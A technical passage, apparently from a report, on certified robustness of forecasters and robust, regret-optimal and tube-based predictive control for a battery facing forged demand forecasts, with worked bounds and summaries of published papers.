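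σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If 99% of copies are acceptable and the user asks for 80%, the formula gives about 1.5σ. The formula makes no assumption about the range of the outputs, but *RS-Reg*'s certificate for an average of many runs requires a bounded range, because one extreme output can pull an average outside the tolerance. With a finite number of runs, that certificate also requires a wider tolerance.

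Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, remove both requirements by trimming. They sort the outputs, discard a fraction α at each end, and average the rest. In the worst case, a single unacceptable output left after trimming makes the average unacceptable, so the guaranteed probability of an acceptable average is the probability that trimming removes every unacceptable output. With 50 noisy copies, each acceptable with probability 0.9, trimming 15% from each end raises the guaranteed probability to 0.94, and trimming 20% raises it to 0.99. If less than about 14% is trimmed from each end, the average can be less likely to be acceptable than the output of a single run.

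They tested the method on a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. On three outdoor scenes, the trimmed model had a lower certified median error than the untrimmed one at every attack size. In the largest scene, the trimmed model roughly matched *RS-Reg*, which had needed a tolerance 200% wider. These certificates rest on 100 samples per image and a confidence level of only 75%, and some images received no certificate.

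For a controller, the larger problem is that P applies to each output separately. If every hour of a 120-hour forecast has P = 0.8, the guarantee allows an average of 24 hours to fall outside the tolerance by any amount. It can't be used to bound the cost unless P is so close to 1 that all the hours are likely to stay within the tolerance. If an operator simply adds up the chances of failure, 99% confidence in all 120 hours together requires about 99.99% in each. The same arithmetic applies to percentiles estimated from random samples.

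Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound the movement of the mean itself, using the spread s of the outputs on noisy copies. Among all functions with that spread, they find the one whose mean moves furthest, which gives

movement ≤ s √(exp(η²/σ²) − 1).

They then add the slope of the smoothed forecast, g, meaning the rate at which it changes in its steepest direction:

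movement ≤ ηg + √(s² − σ²g²) × √(exp(η²/σ²) − 1 − η²/σ²).

The first term is the movement of a straight line with that slope. The second accounts for the part of the spread that the slope doesn't explain, and is zero for a linear forecaster.

| What the operator knows | Smoothed output | η = σ/2 | η = σ | η = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output range R | Mean | 0.20R | 0.38R | 0.68R |
| The spread s | Mean | 0.53s | 1.31s | 7.3s |
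| The spread s and the slope, if the forecaster is linear | Mean | 0.5s | s | 2s |
| The percentiles, if the outputs are normal with spread s | Median | 0.5s | s | 2s |

A bound computed from the spread alone is almost as tight as one computed from the percentiles while the alteration is smaller than the noise, but it loosens quickly for larger alterations. Extreme outputs inflate s but hardly affect the median certificate, which depends on how the outputs fall between particular percentiles.

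Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-trimming on images. For predicting the angle of a rotated handwritten digit to within 10 degrees, the average certified alteration was 0.210 with the slope, 0.090 without it and 0.120 with trimming. For estimating age from photographs to within 6 years, the figures were 2.152, 1.651 and 0.817, and trimming certified nothing for 59 of 100 images. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the probability of 0.9 used throughout is the chance of an acceptable output for trimming, but the statistical confidence in the estimates for Zhang and Frank's method. Their main experiments also leave out Chiang and colleagues' percentile bounds, the natural method to compare against for a forecaster.

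Strictly speaking, the method does not yet produce certificates in practice, because Zhang and Frank estimate the spread and slope from random samples and treat the estimates as normally distributed, which is only approximately true for finite samples. When they attacked 100 smoothed digit predictions, two attacks succeeded with alterations smaller than the certified size, one of them at 39% of that size. For most of the others, the smallest successful alteration they found was two to five times the certified size.

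### Following intervals through the network

Bound propagation is the main alternative to noise. The operator replaces every value in the history with an interval and works out, layer by layer, which values the network could produce. The result requires no sampling and holds with certainty. It applies to the unmodified forecaster, so accuracy on ordinary days doesn't suffer. But the method requires full access to the model, so it can't certify a forecaster that the operator can use only through someone else's service. Yoon and colleagues turned to smoothing because they considered methods that certify networks by directly controlling their sensitivity to be limited to networks of moderate size.

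The simplest version, plain interval arithmetic, works poorly on recurrent forecasters because it does not track how errors relate to each other. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1.2 times the last value minus 0.5 times the one before, and feeds each prediction back in. If the last two values may each be off by 1, the forecast 24 steps ahead changes by less than 0.001, because the two terms largely cancel and the error dies away. Interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated at every step and gives a bound of about 28,000. More refined versions carry linear expressions in the original errors. They solve this example exactly, but have to approximate at every non-linear step in a real network. Attention makes this harder in a transformer because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

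Smoothing avoids the problem because it requires no analysis of the intermediate steps. If it were applied to the same 24-step forecast, the results would hardly vary.

### From the altered history to the cost

Joining a forecast certificate to a controller takes one more step. The regret of a fixed plan is a quadratic form in the forecast error, so its square root behaves like a length and obeys the triangle inequality. The error in an attacked forecast is the shift caused by the attack plus the error the forecast would have had anyway. If the first has L2 size at most r and the second at most e, both over the whole plan, then

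√regret ≤ √ψ₁ × r + √ψ₁ × e, so regret ≤ ψ₁(r + e)²,

where ψ₁ is the regret from the worst error of size 1. Both sizes must refer to the same forecaster. Smoothing usually changes the ordinary error, so e has to come from the smoothed forecaster's record and not the original's.

For the battery's 120-hour plan, ψ₁ is about 5,884. Suppose the noisy forecasts for each hour are normally distributed with a spread of 0.5, about 3% of a typical demand of 15, and the operator uses the median. An alteration half the size of the noise can then move each hour's forecast by at most 0.25, so over 120 hours r = 0.25 × √120, or about 2.7. With an ordinary error of 5, again about 3% an hour, the bound on regret is roughly 352,000, compared with a total cost of around 28,000 for an ordinary stretch.

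Most of that figure is slack. The formula treats the ordinary error as if an attacker had chosen it, but a random error of size 5 causes a regret of only about 1,500. Using 1,500 for the ordinary part reduces the bound to about 62,000, although the bound then relies on the forecaster performing as it has in the past. Keeping the hourly limits, instead of merging them into a single r, reduces it further to about 53,000. For this battery, the worst case is every hourly forecast being off by the full 0.25 in the same direction.

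It is unclear whether one alteration to the history could do that. Median certificates cover each hour separately, so they can't rule it out. Means are easier to combine, because a weighted sum of hourly means is the mean of the weighted sum. An operator can therefore apply Zhang and Frank's spread bound to the combinations of hours that matter most to the battery. The bound on regret falls to about 3,500 if the noisy forecasts vary independently from hour to hour, but is about 59,000 if all hours rise and fall together. The operator can use the same noisy runs to measure which case is closer. The earlier attacks on time-series foundation models changed the overall shape of a forecast more easily than a short segment, which suggests that for many forecasters the hours tend to move together.

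These figures hold only if the attacker changes the history by no more than η and does not alter the forecast itself. An attacker who can replace the forecast on its way to the controller bypasses the certificate. The regret bound, like ψ₁, also requires a fixed plan with no active limits. The forecast certificate requires neither, so the controller can treat r + e as the error bound δ on the forecast it receives and choose its actions accordingly.

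## Re-optimising when the size of the error is known

A bound δ on the forecast error may come from a certificate for the forecaster or from an assumption about the attacker. In either case, a controller that fixes its whole plan in advance and knows nothing about the error except its size should choose the same plan as it would without the bound.

### Why caution doesn't help a fixed plan

The proof is original and starts from the regret formula for fixed plans. If a plan differs from the best one by a vector of actions g, its regret is gᵀWg. Multiplying every vector of actions by the square root of W turns the regret into an ordinary squared length.

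In these rescaled units, let a be the gap between the face-value plan and the best plan for some true series within the bound. The face-value plan then has a regret of |a|². Because the bound is symmetric, the forecast error could equally have had the opposite sign. Action errors are linear in forecast errors, so the gap would then be −a. Now suppose the controller shifts its plan by d. Its regret in the two cases is

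|a + d|² = |a|² + 2a·d + |d|²

|−a + d|² = |a|² − 2a·d + |d|².

The average of the two is |a|² + |d|², so at least one is that large. For the worst error of size δ, |a|² equals δ²ψ₁, where ψ₁ is the regret from the worst error of size 1. Every other plan therefore has a worst-case regret of at least δ²ψ₁ + |d|², compared with δ²ψ₁ for the face-value plan.

For the two-hour battery that receives the forecast (2, 1) with δ = 1, a suspicious operator might discharge 1.7 in the first hour instead of 2.0. This reduces the regret from 1.89 to 0.83 if the forecast is too high in the most damaging way, but raises it from 1.89 to 3.50 if the forecast is too low by the same amounts.

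This settles part of the question that Li and colleagues left open. For a fixed plan, changing the cost weights, shortening the window or editing the series would only produce another plan, and every plan other than the face-value plan has a worse guarantee. Choosing at random between plans doesn't help, because the same averaging argument applies to the expected regret. The face-value plan also has the lowest cost on days when the forecast is correct, so the operator has no trade-off to make.

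The result depends on judging plans by regret. Minimising the worst-case cost gives a different plan. For example, a one-hour battery might start at its target, with a demand forecast of 10 that may be wrong by up to 3. The best discharge is half the true demand.

| Plan | Discharge | Cost if demand is 7 | Cost if demand is 10 | Cost if demand is 13 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
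| Face value | 5 | 29 | 50 | 89 | 4.5 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 6.5 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 84.5 | 18 |

The second plan prepares for the highest possible demand. It cuts the largest possible bill by 5%, but costs 9% more when the forecast is right and quadruples the worst-case regret. It could suit an operator who would go bankrupt if the bill reached 89, but one who wants to stay close to the original cost, which was the aim in 2022, has little reason to choose it.

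### Independent facts about the series

The proof fails when the operator can rule out some errors on one side, because a and −a are then no longer both possible. Suppose the same operator knows from an independent source that demand is between 4 and 9. The forecast puts it between 7 and 13, so the true value is between 7 and 9. Planning for 8 reduces the worst error from 3 to 1. Regret grows with the square of the error, so the worst-case regret falls from 4.5 to 0.5. Capping the forecast at 9 instead would leave a worst error of 2 and a worst-case regret of 2.

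Over several hours, the controller has to find the plan that minimises the largest regret across the remaining series. If distance is measured by √regret, this is the plan for the centre of the smallest ball that contains those series.

Suppose a supply contract fixes total demand over the 120 hours, and the received series adds up to 60 more than that. The possible errors are then centred on an excess of 0.5 in every hour, so the controller should subtract 0.5 from each value. With δ = 20, the bound allows a total squared error of 400, and this excess accounts for 30 of it. The remaining error must sum to zero, so the earlier figure for attacks that keep the total unchanged applies, and the bound on regret falls from about 2.35 million to about 540,000.

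If the received total had matched the contract, the controller would have had nothing to subtract and would have kept the same plan. The side information would still have improved its guarantee by lowering the bound to about 584,000.

### Re-solving from the measured charge

A battery provides some information of its own, since its charge shows the accumulated effect of every past error. A controller that re-solves each hour uses this automatically. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, quote a formula from earlier work for the action that such a controller takes when the forecast stays the same throughout. For the battery it becomes

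u(t) = 0.618 × [x(t) + Ŝ(t) + 0.382 Ŝ(t+1) + 0.382² Ŝ(t+2) + …].

The formula requires a weight P on the final charge to account for costs after the window ends. P is the lowest future cost per squared unit of charge, found by solving the Riccati equation. For the battery, this equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P ≈ 1.618.

The formula leads to a bound on regret, again an original calculation. Let e(t) be the amount by which the forecast is too high in hour t. The controller's discharge then differs from the best one available at its current charge by 0.618 times the weighted sum

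e(t) + 0.382 e(t+1) + 0.382² e(t+2) + …

Each such departure adds 1 + P = 2.618 times its square to the cost. Since 2.618 × 0.618² = 1, the total regret is simply the sum over all hours of these weighted sums squared. The weights add up to at most 1.618, so the regret is at most 1.618² times the total squared error:

regret ≤ 2.618 δ², for any horizon.

For the fixed 120-hour plan, the corresponding figure is 5,884δ². The difference comes from persistent errors. If the forecast is too high by 1 in every hour, a fixed plan drains about one more unit from the battery each hour for as long as the plan runs, whereas a controller that re-solves settles with the battery 1.618 below its target. With re-solving, the worst error is only about 2.2 times as damaging as a random error of the same size, compared with 98 times for the fixed plan.

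Comparing this with the 8,500% cost increase that Li and colleagues measured assumes that their experiments used fixed plans, as their formula for the attack does. The experiments score each attack with J(u*(x₀; Ŝ); S, x₀), the cost of actions computed from the starting charge and the received series alone.

The published numbers also suggest that the controller did not re-solve each hour. If it had, the worst error at δ = 20 would have added at most 1,047 to the cost. For that to be an 8,500% increase, five ordinary days would have to cost about 12, which implies a typical hourly demand of about 0.3. The forged series, wrong by about 1.8 in a typical hour, would then have been several times larger than the real one, too large a change to be described as minuscule.

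On the same battery with the same error bound, re-solving each hour would have limited the increase to about 4% of the cost of an ordinary stretch, which is roughly 28,000. The experiments gave the final charge a weight of 1 instead of 1.618, but the 2.618δ² bound holds for that weight too. Most of the damage reported in 2022 depends on a controller that does not check its battery again after the first hour.

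The bound assumes that one forecast stays in force for the whole period. Many operators receive a new forecast every hour, and an attacker could forge each one separately. If δ limits the error in each forecast separately, the worst regret is about 1.17δ² per hour. At δ = 20, this comes to around 56,000 over 120 hours, or twice the ordinary cost. To do that much damage, the attacker would have to make the value for the coming hour wrong by about 18 every time. That is more than the typical demand of 15, so even a crude plausibility check should catch it. A limit h on the error in each individual value is more useful here, because it bounds the regret at 2.618h² per hour however often the attacker changes the forecast.

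The calculation also leaves out limits on charge and power, and it requires an accurate reading of the charge.

### Correcting harder than usual

For a quadratic cost without limits, re-solving gives the same result as following the original plan with a correction:

discharge = planned discharge + K × (measured charge − planned charge).

The factor K is the feedback gain, and re-solving sets it to 0.618. This value is optimal when forecast errors are random and independent from hour to hour. An attacker would push the errors in the same direction for hours, which favours a stronger correction. Adjusting the gain in the optimisation therefore helps when the controller uses feedback.

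Write "unforeseen demand" for the true value minus the forecast. The deviation of the charge from its planned level follows

deviation(t+1) = (1 − K) × deviation(t) + unforeseen demand(t).

Two measures describe how well a gain K handles this, and both count only the squared departures of charge and discharge from the plan. The nominal cost is the average cost per hour when unforeseen demand is random with variance 1, and equals (1 + K²) / (1 − (1 − K)²). The worst-case squared gain is the largest possible ratio of total cost to total squared unforeseen demand. For K up to 1 it equals (1 + K²) / K², and errors that never change sign come closest to it. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the nominal cost. H-infinity control, the classical form of robust control, minimises the worst-case squared gain. For the battery this gives K = 1, so the controller tries to remove the entire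 deviation every hour.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looks for gains between those of LQR and H-infinity control. It models the problem as a game in which the disturbance is the sum of random noise and a push chosen by an attacker. The attacker sees the state and the noise only up to the present, and the average squared push may not exceed a budget ε. The controller chooses the gain with the lowest expected cost against the most damaging pushes. With ε = 0, the game reduces to the LQR problem, and without noise it becomes the H-infinity problem.

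To solve the game, Lee and colleagues first replace the budget with a price. The attacker may push as hard as it likes, but pays γ² for every squared unit. The solution then works backwards from the last hour, as it does for LQR. Let P now be the future cost per squared unit of deviation when both sides play as well as they can. In each hour, three relations hold for the battery:

- the attacker's best push raises the value of a squared unit from P to M = γ²P / (γ² − P)
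- the controller's best reply is the gain K = M / (1 + M)
- P must equal 1 + K for the solution to repeat from hour to hour.

Together these form the modified Riccati equation, which for the battery simplifies to

K(K + 1) = γ² / (γ² − 1).

A very high penalty γ² deters the attacker, so the right-hand side approaches 1 and K returns to 0.618. Lowering the penalty raises the gain K. The method breaks down when P reaches γ², because each push then benefits the attacker at least as much as the penalty offsets, and the damage has no limit. For the battery, this happens at γ² = 2, where K reaches 1.

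An operator is more likely to have a budget ε in mind than a penalty γ, so the last step is to search for the γ that matches ε. For each trial value of γ, the algorithm computes the average size of the attacker's best attack. The penalty is too high if the result is below ε and too low if it is above. The algorithm repeatedly halves the interval of possible values until the two match. For the battery with noise of variance 1, γ = 2 corresponds to ε = 0.76. At that penalty, the attacker's best strategy is to push the charge 78% further in the direction it is already heading.

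The table compares the three gains for the battery. The last column gives the average hourly cost under noise combined with the worst attack of budget 0.76.

| Gain | Nominal cost | Worst-case squared gain | Cost under noise and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.618 (LQR) | 1.618 | 3.618 | 6.49 |
| K = 0.758 (γ = 2) | 1.673 | 2.739 | 6.16 |
| K = 1 (H-infinity) | 2 | 2 | 6.99 |

The middle gain has a 3% higher control cost than LQR on ordinary days and a 5% lower one under the attack it was designed for. Both differences are small compared with the effect of re-solving alone. The H-infinity gain reacts so strongly to ordinary noise that it does worse than LQR even under this attack. It does better than LQR only once the attacker's budget reaches about twice the noise variance.

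The method therefore requires an operator to know the sizes of both the noise and the attack, while LQR requires neither. Over 120 hours, an L2 bound of δ corresponds to a budget of δ²/120, and an ordinary forecast error of size 5 corresponds to a variance of 25/120. With that much ordinary error, γ = 2 is the right setting for an attack of about δ = 4.3. For the largest 2022 attack, where δ = 20, the search would give a gain much closer to 1.

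### The price on ordinary days

How much nominal performance a more robust gain gives up depends on the system. Lee and colleagues start from an exact expression for the loss, which in the battery's case is

extra nominal cost = 2.618 × (K − 0.618)² × (variance of the deviation).

The loss grows with the square of the change in the controller gain K. For large γ, that change is roughly proportional to 1/γ², so the loss shrinks as 1/γ⁴. The worst-case squared gain improves in direct proportion to the change in K, so a small change adds robustness with very little loss. Setting γ = 4 gives the battery a controller gain of 0.647, which raises the nominal cost by 0.16% and lowers the worst-case squared gain by 6%. Moving from γ = 2 to the H-infinity gain has a much larger effect on the nominal cost, raising it by 20% while reducing the worst case by 27%.

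For general systems, Lee and colleagues prove that the loss is, up to constants, at most σ²/(γ⁴ν) and at least σ²η²/γ⁴, where σ² is the noise variance. Both ν and η come from controllability gramians, matrices that describe how strongly an input can move each part of a system's state. ν is the smallest singular value of the gramian for the controller's actions, so it is small when the actions can hardly move some part of the state. η is the largest singular value of the gramian for the disturbances with the ordinary LQR controller running, so it is large when disturbances can still move some part of the state a long way.

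The battery is an easy case because every discharge acts directly on its single state. Robustness would reduce performance more in a system with two stores if the controller could reach one of them only through a thin cable from the other. To correct the far store, the controller would have to make large, abrupt changes to the near one, which would worsen performance on ordinary days too.

The paper's numerical example has two states, and the action reaches the first only through the second, with a coupling strength ρ. Lee and colleagues designed controllers for attack budgets from 0 to 0.1 and plotted each one's nominal cost against its cost under an attack of budget 0.1. With weaker coupling, the whole curve moved to higher costs and grew wider, so the operator gave up more nominal performance in going from one end to the other. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the LQR and robust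 controllers narrowed steadily. The costs did not keep falling, because strong coupling also lets disturbances to the second state spread to the first.

The upper bound applies only when γ is large enough, and it can be very loose. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed the equivalent bounds for estimating a single state from noisy measurements in a follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. The lower bound stayed close to the true loss, while the upper bound exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. An operator can use such bounds to see which features of a system increase the performance lost to robustness, but would need to compute the nominal cost directly, as in the battery table, to know how large that loss is.

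The 2022 paper's other test compared four controllers on a linearised model of a Boeing 747 in flight, under three kinds of disturbance. Under plain random noise, LQR did best and the adversarially robust controller came close. The robust controller did best under noise combined with the worst attack of budget 0.5, which it was designed for. It also did best when the noise had an average that drifted slowly up and down, even though this drift was not adversarial. This is encouraging for the battery, since forecasts commonly stay too high or too low for many hours without any attack.

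### When the charge reading is noisy

A stronger correction also passes more measurement noise into the actions. Suppose the battery's charge reading has random errors of variance r. By this report's own calculation, these add 1.0r to the average hourly cost when K = 0.618, 1.5r when K = 0.758 and 3.0r when K = 1. With a poor sensor, raising the gain to counter a false forecast may therefore increase the total cost.

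The 2023 paper extends the game to this case by letting both noise and attacks affect the measurements. The controller then needs a state estimator as well as a gain, and the two designs depend on each other because the attacker's best attack links the current estimation error to future costs. This gives a set of coupled equations in four unknown matrices. Lee and colleagues know of no numerical method proven to converge to the solution. They propose fixing some of the unknowns, solving for the others, and then alternating, which worked well in their experiments.

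Those experiments show that difficulty in controlling a system and difficulty in measuring it compound each other. In the two-state example, the trade-off between nominal and attacked cost was more severe when weak coupling made the system hard to measure as well as hard to control. In a second example, a controller balances a pole using camera images of one point on it. A lower point reveals less about the pole's movement, and the trade-off worsened as the point moved down. For a battery operator, this suggests that a better charge sensor might be a cheaper defence than a more cautious controller.

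### Designing for regret directly

H-infinity control protects against large costs, including those that no controller could have avoided. In *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020), Goel and Hassibi focus instead on regret. This is the extra cost a controller incurs compared with a "clairvoyant" controller that knows every disturbance in advance. They look for the controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of regret to total squared disturbance. Their method tests whether any controller can achieve a given ratio and uses bisection to approach the lowest achievable one.

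*Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit solution that needs no such search. The clairvoyant controller's actions depend partly on future disturbances, which a real controller can't know. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore means finding the rule based on the past that best approximates a rule based on the future. This is the Nehari problem, which has a known solution for linear systems. The paper also proves that no nonlinear controller can achieve a lower worst-case regret than the best linear one.

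For the battery, their formula gives a worst-case regret of 1.371δ². Working through the solution by hand gives a simple rule. The controller re-solves as before, then discharges an extra 0.276 times the previous hour's unforeseen demand. If demand exceeded the forecast in the last hour, the controller acts as if part of that excess will recur.

| Rule | Worst-case regret | Nominal cost | Worst-case squared gain |
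|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solving only (K = 0.618) | 2.618δ² | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| K = 0.758 | 1.739δ² | 1.673 | 2.739 |
| K = 1 | 1.8δ² | 2 | 2 |
| Regret-optimal rule | 1.371δ² | 1.818 | 2.371 |

The regret-optimal rule nearly halves the bound that re-solving achieves, but raises the nominal cost by 12%. Over a long horizon, its regret is 1.371 per squared unit of error whatever the error's shape, so an attacker who knows the battery perfectly can do no more harm than random error of the same size. The gain of 0.758 seems better for most operators, since it achieves about 70% of the improvement and raises the nominal cost by 3%.

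On larger systems, the loss in performance varies widely. Sabag and colleagues report the average cost under random noise and the worst-case regret for three standard test models.

| System | Average cost: LQR | Average cost: regret-optimal | Average cost: H-infinity | Regret: LQR | Regret: regret-optimal | Regret: H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 1.09 | 71.9 | 131 | 221 | 72.3 | 131 |
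| Aircraft | 16,100 | 18,800 | 1,410,000 | 1,400,000 | 955,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Chemical reactor | 262 | 3,380 | 4,400 | 12,600 | 3,320 | 4,360 |

The paper's abstract describes the regret-optimal controller as generally close to the best achievable in both average and worst-case cost. This is fair for the aircraft, where the average cost rises by 17%, and for a randomly generated six-state system, where it rises from 8.85 to 9.34. But the average cost is 13 times that of LQR for the reactor and 66 times for the helicopter. An operator who expects few attacks would be unlikely to accept such increases. Lee and colleagues note that there is no general account of how much performance regret-based designs give up for robustness, and the helicopter result shows why one would be useful.

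Related work applies the same objective to other problems. *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (2021) compares estimators with a clairvoyant estimator that has seen all the data. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020), also by Goel and Hassibi, deals with noisy measurements. It measures regret against a benchmark controller that the designer chooses, and counts the measurement noise as part of the disturbance.

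Competitive control minimises the worst-case ratio of the controller's cost to the clairvoyant controller's cost, called the competitive ratio, instead of the difference between them. Goel and Hassibi developed this approach in *Competitive Control*, and Sabag, Hassibi and colleagues pursued it further in a later paper on optimal competitive-ratio control. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) cites both.

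For a battery with no forecast, this objective does not change the gain. By an original calculation, LQR's cost over a long horizon is 3.618 times the clairvoyant cost for every demand series, and no controller can guarantee a lower ratio. The H-infinity gain, K = 1, has a worst-case ratio of 10. This occurs when demand alternates between high and low every hour, because K = 1 responds to every swing while a clairvoyant controller would let most of them cancel out.

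## Keeping limits on charge and power under a bounded error

Re-solving from the measured charge keeps the cost of a bounded forecast error low, but doesn't ensure that the battery stays within its limits. Goulart, Kerrigan and Ralph point out in *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints* that the best plan nearly always runs along or close to some limit. An error in the wrong direction then breaks the limit before the controller can respond.

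In the earlier example of the two-hour battery with the forecast (2, 1), the charge fell below its limit of 0.5 when the true first value was 1. To be sure of staying within the limit when the first value may be too high by 1, the controller can discharge at most 1.5 in the first hour instead of the planned 2.0. This raises the cost from 8.0 to 8.6 if the forecast turns out to be right. Such caution didn't help a fixed plan judged only by its regret, because errors in the two directions balanced each other. They don't balance here, because only a charge that is too low breaches the limit.

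A false series can also leave the controller with no feasible plan. In the larger examples below, the charge must stay within 8 of half full, the battery can discharge between 0 and 20 an hour, and true demand is always between 12 and 18. In the battery's sign convention, demand raises the charge figure and discharging lowers it. If the battery is half full and the received series gives a demand of 30 for the next hour, the charge would exceed its limit even at full discharge, so the optimisation has no solution. Much smaller errors can have the same effect in systems with less room to spare. If the battery could discharge only 15 an hour and were already at its upper limit, a forecast of 15.2 instead of 15 would be enough. Li and colleagues list infeasibility as a possible aim of an attack but do not test it.

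### A reserve around the planned path

Robust MPC avoids both problems by planning for every error in a stated set. The standard approach for linear systems surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains every path the system could take under those errors (Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues, 2021, *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*).

The first step is to choose the set of errors to allow. Suppose each hour's forecast may be wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction, a little under 3% of a typical demand of 15. An L2 bound loose enough to allow 24 such errors would require a tube more than three times as wide, so an hourly bound is more useful here.

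Next, the controller commits to a planned path and corrects deviations from it with the usual feedback gain of 0.618. Each hour, the correction leaves 38% of the previous deviation, and the new forecast error adds at most 0.4. The deviation can reach 0.40 after one hour, 0.55 after two and 0.61 after three, but never exceeds 0.4/0.618, or about 0.65. These widths form the tube. The corrections need at most 0.618 × 0.65 = 0.4 of power.

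The controller then tightens its limits by these amounts. The planned charge must stay within 7.6 of half full after the first hour and within about 7.35 later, and the planned discharge must stay between 0.4 and 19.6. Within the tightened limits, the controller still minimises the ordinary cost for the received series. If the planned path meets the tightened limits, the real path meets the original limits for every error in the set.

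A stronger correction makes the tube narrower. For this battery, a gain of K requires a charge reserve of 0.4/K, while the power reserve is 0.4 for every gain up to 1. Systems that correct their errors slowly need much wider tubes. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the same kind of recursion to a two-wheeled balancing robot. In its design, 81.5% of the tube's width carries over from each step to the next, so the tube can grow to 5.4 times its width after one step, compared with 1.6 times for the battery.

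The last requirement is a terminal set, a range of charge in which the planned path must end and from which some simple rule keeps the limits indefinitely. Without it, a 24-hour plan could meet every limit and still end at a charge from which a later breach is unavoidable. One such rule is to discharge the forecast demand plus 0.618 times the charge, measured from half full. If the battery starts within 3.2 of half full, it is within 0.382 × 3.2 + 0.4 ≈ 1.6 an hour later, and the discharge never exceeds 18 + 0.618 × 3.2, which is just under 20. So 3.2 is a valid range, and after subtracting the tube, the plan must end within 2.55 of half full.

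Sieber and colleagues describe two common versions of the method. In the version above, the tube starts with zero width at the measured charge and then widens. The other version uses the full width of 0.65 from the start, but lets the optimiser begin the planned path anywhere within 0.65 of the measured charge. Their own method chooses the corrections together with the plan instead of fixing a gain in advance, and requires the effect of each error to disappear after a set number of steps.

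### Why the next problem always has a solution

MPC solves a new problem every hour, so the design must guarantee that whenever the current problem has a solution, the next one does too, whatever error occurs in between. This property is called recursive feasibility, and *Once upon a time step* (2023) notes that it already implies that the system stays within its limits.

For the battery, the proof adapts the old plan. Suppose the controller carries out the first hour of a feasible plan, and demand in that hour differs from the forecast by w. The charge is now w away from the planned path. The new plan follows the rest of the old one and adds the usual corrections. After i more hours, its distance from the old path is 0.382ⁱ × w, which is at most 0.382ⁱ × 0.4.

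The new problem also leaves more room, because an hour that was i + 1 steps away in the old problem is only i steps away in the new one, and the tube there is narrower by exactly 0.382ⁱ × 0.4. The adapted plan therefore still fits within the tightened limits. The same argument works for power, with both amounts multiplied by 0.618.

Only the final hour is missing, because the new window extends one hour further than the old one. The terminal rule supplies that hour's action, and the range of 3.2 was chosen so that the path remains inside it. So at least one feasible plan exists, and the optimiser will use it or find a better one. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) proves the same property for nonlinear systems. Its controller calculates the tube's width while planning, and the proof shows by induction that the new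 tube fits inside the old one.

The battery proof assumes that the forecast for the overlapping hours stays the same. If a revised forecast arrives every hour, two forecasts for the same hour can differ by 0.8 while both are within 0.4 of the truth, and the new problem may have no solution. The controller can then keep its last feasible plan, which remains safe with its corrections because the true series is still within 0.4 of the forecast behind that plan.

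### Other plans for the same errors

Suppose the battery had to follow a fixed plan for 24 hours. The errors could all go in the same direction, so it would need a charge reserve of 24 × 0.4 = 9.6. This battery has only 8 on either side of half full, so no fixed plan can guarantee that it stays within its limits. Goulart and colleagues say that control specialists consider such plans unacceptable for this reason, even though they are easy to compute.

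The opposite extreme is a min-max plan with a separate action for every possible history of errors. It stays within the limits whenever any method can. But even if each hourly error can only be +0.4 or −0.4, the plan must specify about 16.8 million actions over 24 hours. Goulart and colleagues describe such methods as intractable for all but the smallest problems.

Plans that are affine in past errors are a compromise. Each discharge is a base amount plus a weighted sum of the errors so far, which the controller can work out from its own charge:

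u(i) = v(i) + M(i,0) w(0) + … + M(i,i−1) w(i−1).

The optimiser chooses both the base amounts v and the weights M on past errors. This problem is convex. Choosing weights on past states instead would make it non-convex, and a solver can get stuck on a poor solution to a non-convex problem. Goulart and Kerrigan, in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, show that the two forms describe the same set of policies, which includes fixed plans and plans with a fixed gain.

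| Plan | Numbers to choose for 24 hours | Charge reserve | Power reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 24 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Tube with gain 0.618 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Affine in past errors | 300 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Min-max with an action for every history | about 16.8 million | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gap between the tube and the affine plan is small here, and setting the gain to 1 would close it. The gap widens when power is scarce. Suppose the battery can spare only 0.2 of power for corrections. A tube then needs a gain of about 0.03, and its charge reserve over 24 hours is 6.9. An affine plan can correct half of each error in the following hour and leave the rest uncorrected, which takes 0.2 of power and 5.0 of charge. No rule can manage with less charge at that power limit, because 24 errors in the same direction add up to 9.6 and 23 corrections of 0.2 remove only 4.6.

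The affine plan takes more computation. When a solver handles the problem directly, its work per iteration grows with the sixth power of the number of hours, so doubling the window multiplies the work by 64. Goulart and colleagues reorganise the problem so that the work grows with the cube, and doubling the window multiplies it by 8. Their method applies when each error has its own upper and lower bound, as in the battery example, or when the errors are linear combinations of such bounded quantities. It minimises the cost of the path without errors, which keeps the cost function simple, but still enforces the limits for every error in the set.

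### When only some of the hours can be wrong

An operator may have reason to think that only a few values are false. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the user choose a budget Γ, the number of uncertain quantities that can take their worst values at the same time. The plan must stay within its limits whichever Γ quantities those are. A linear problem stays linear after this change, so it's barely harder to solve.

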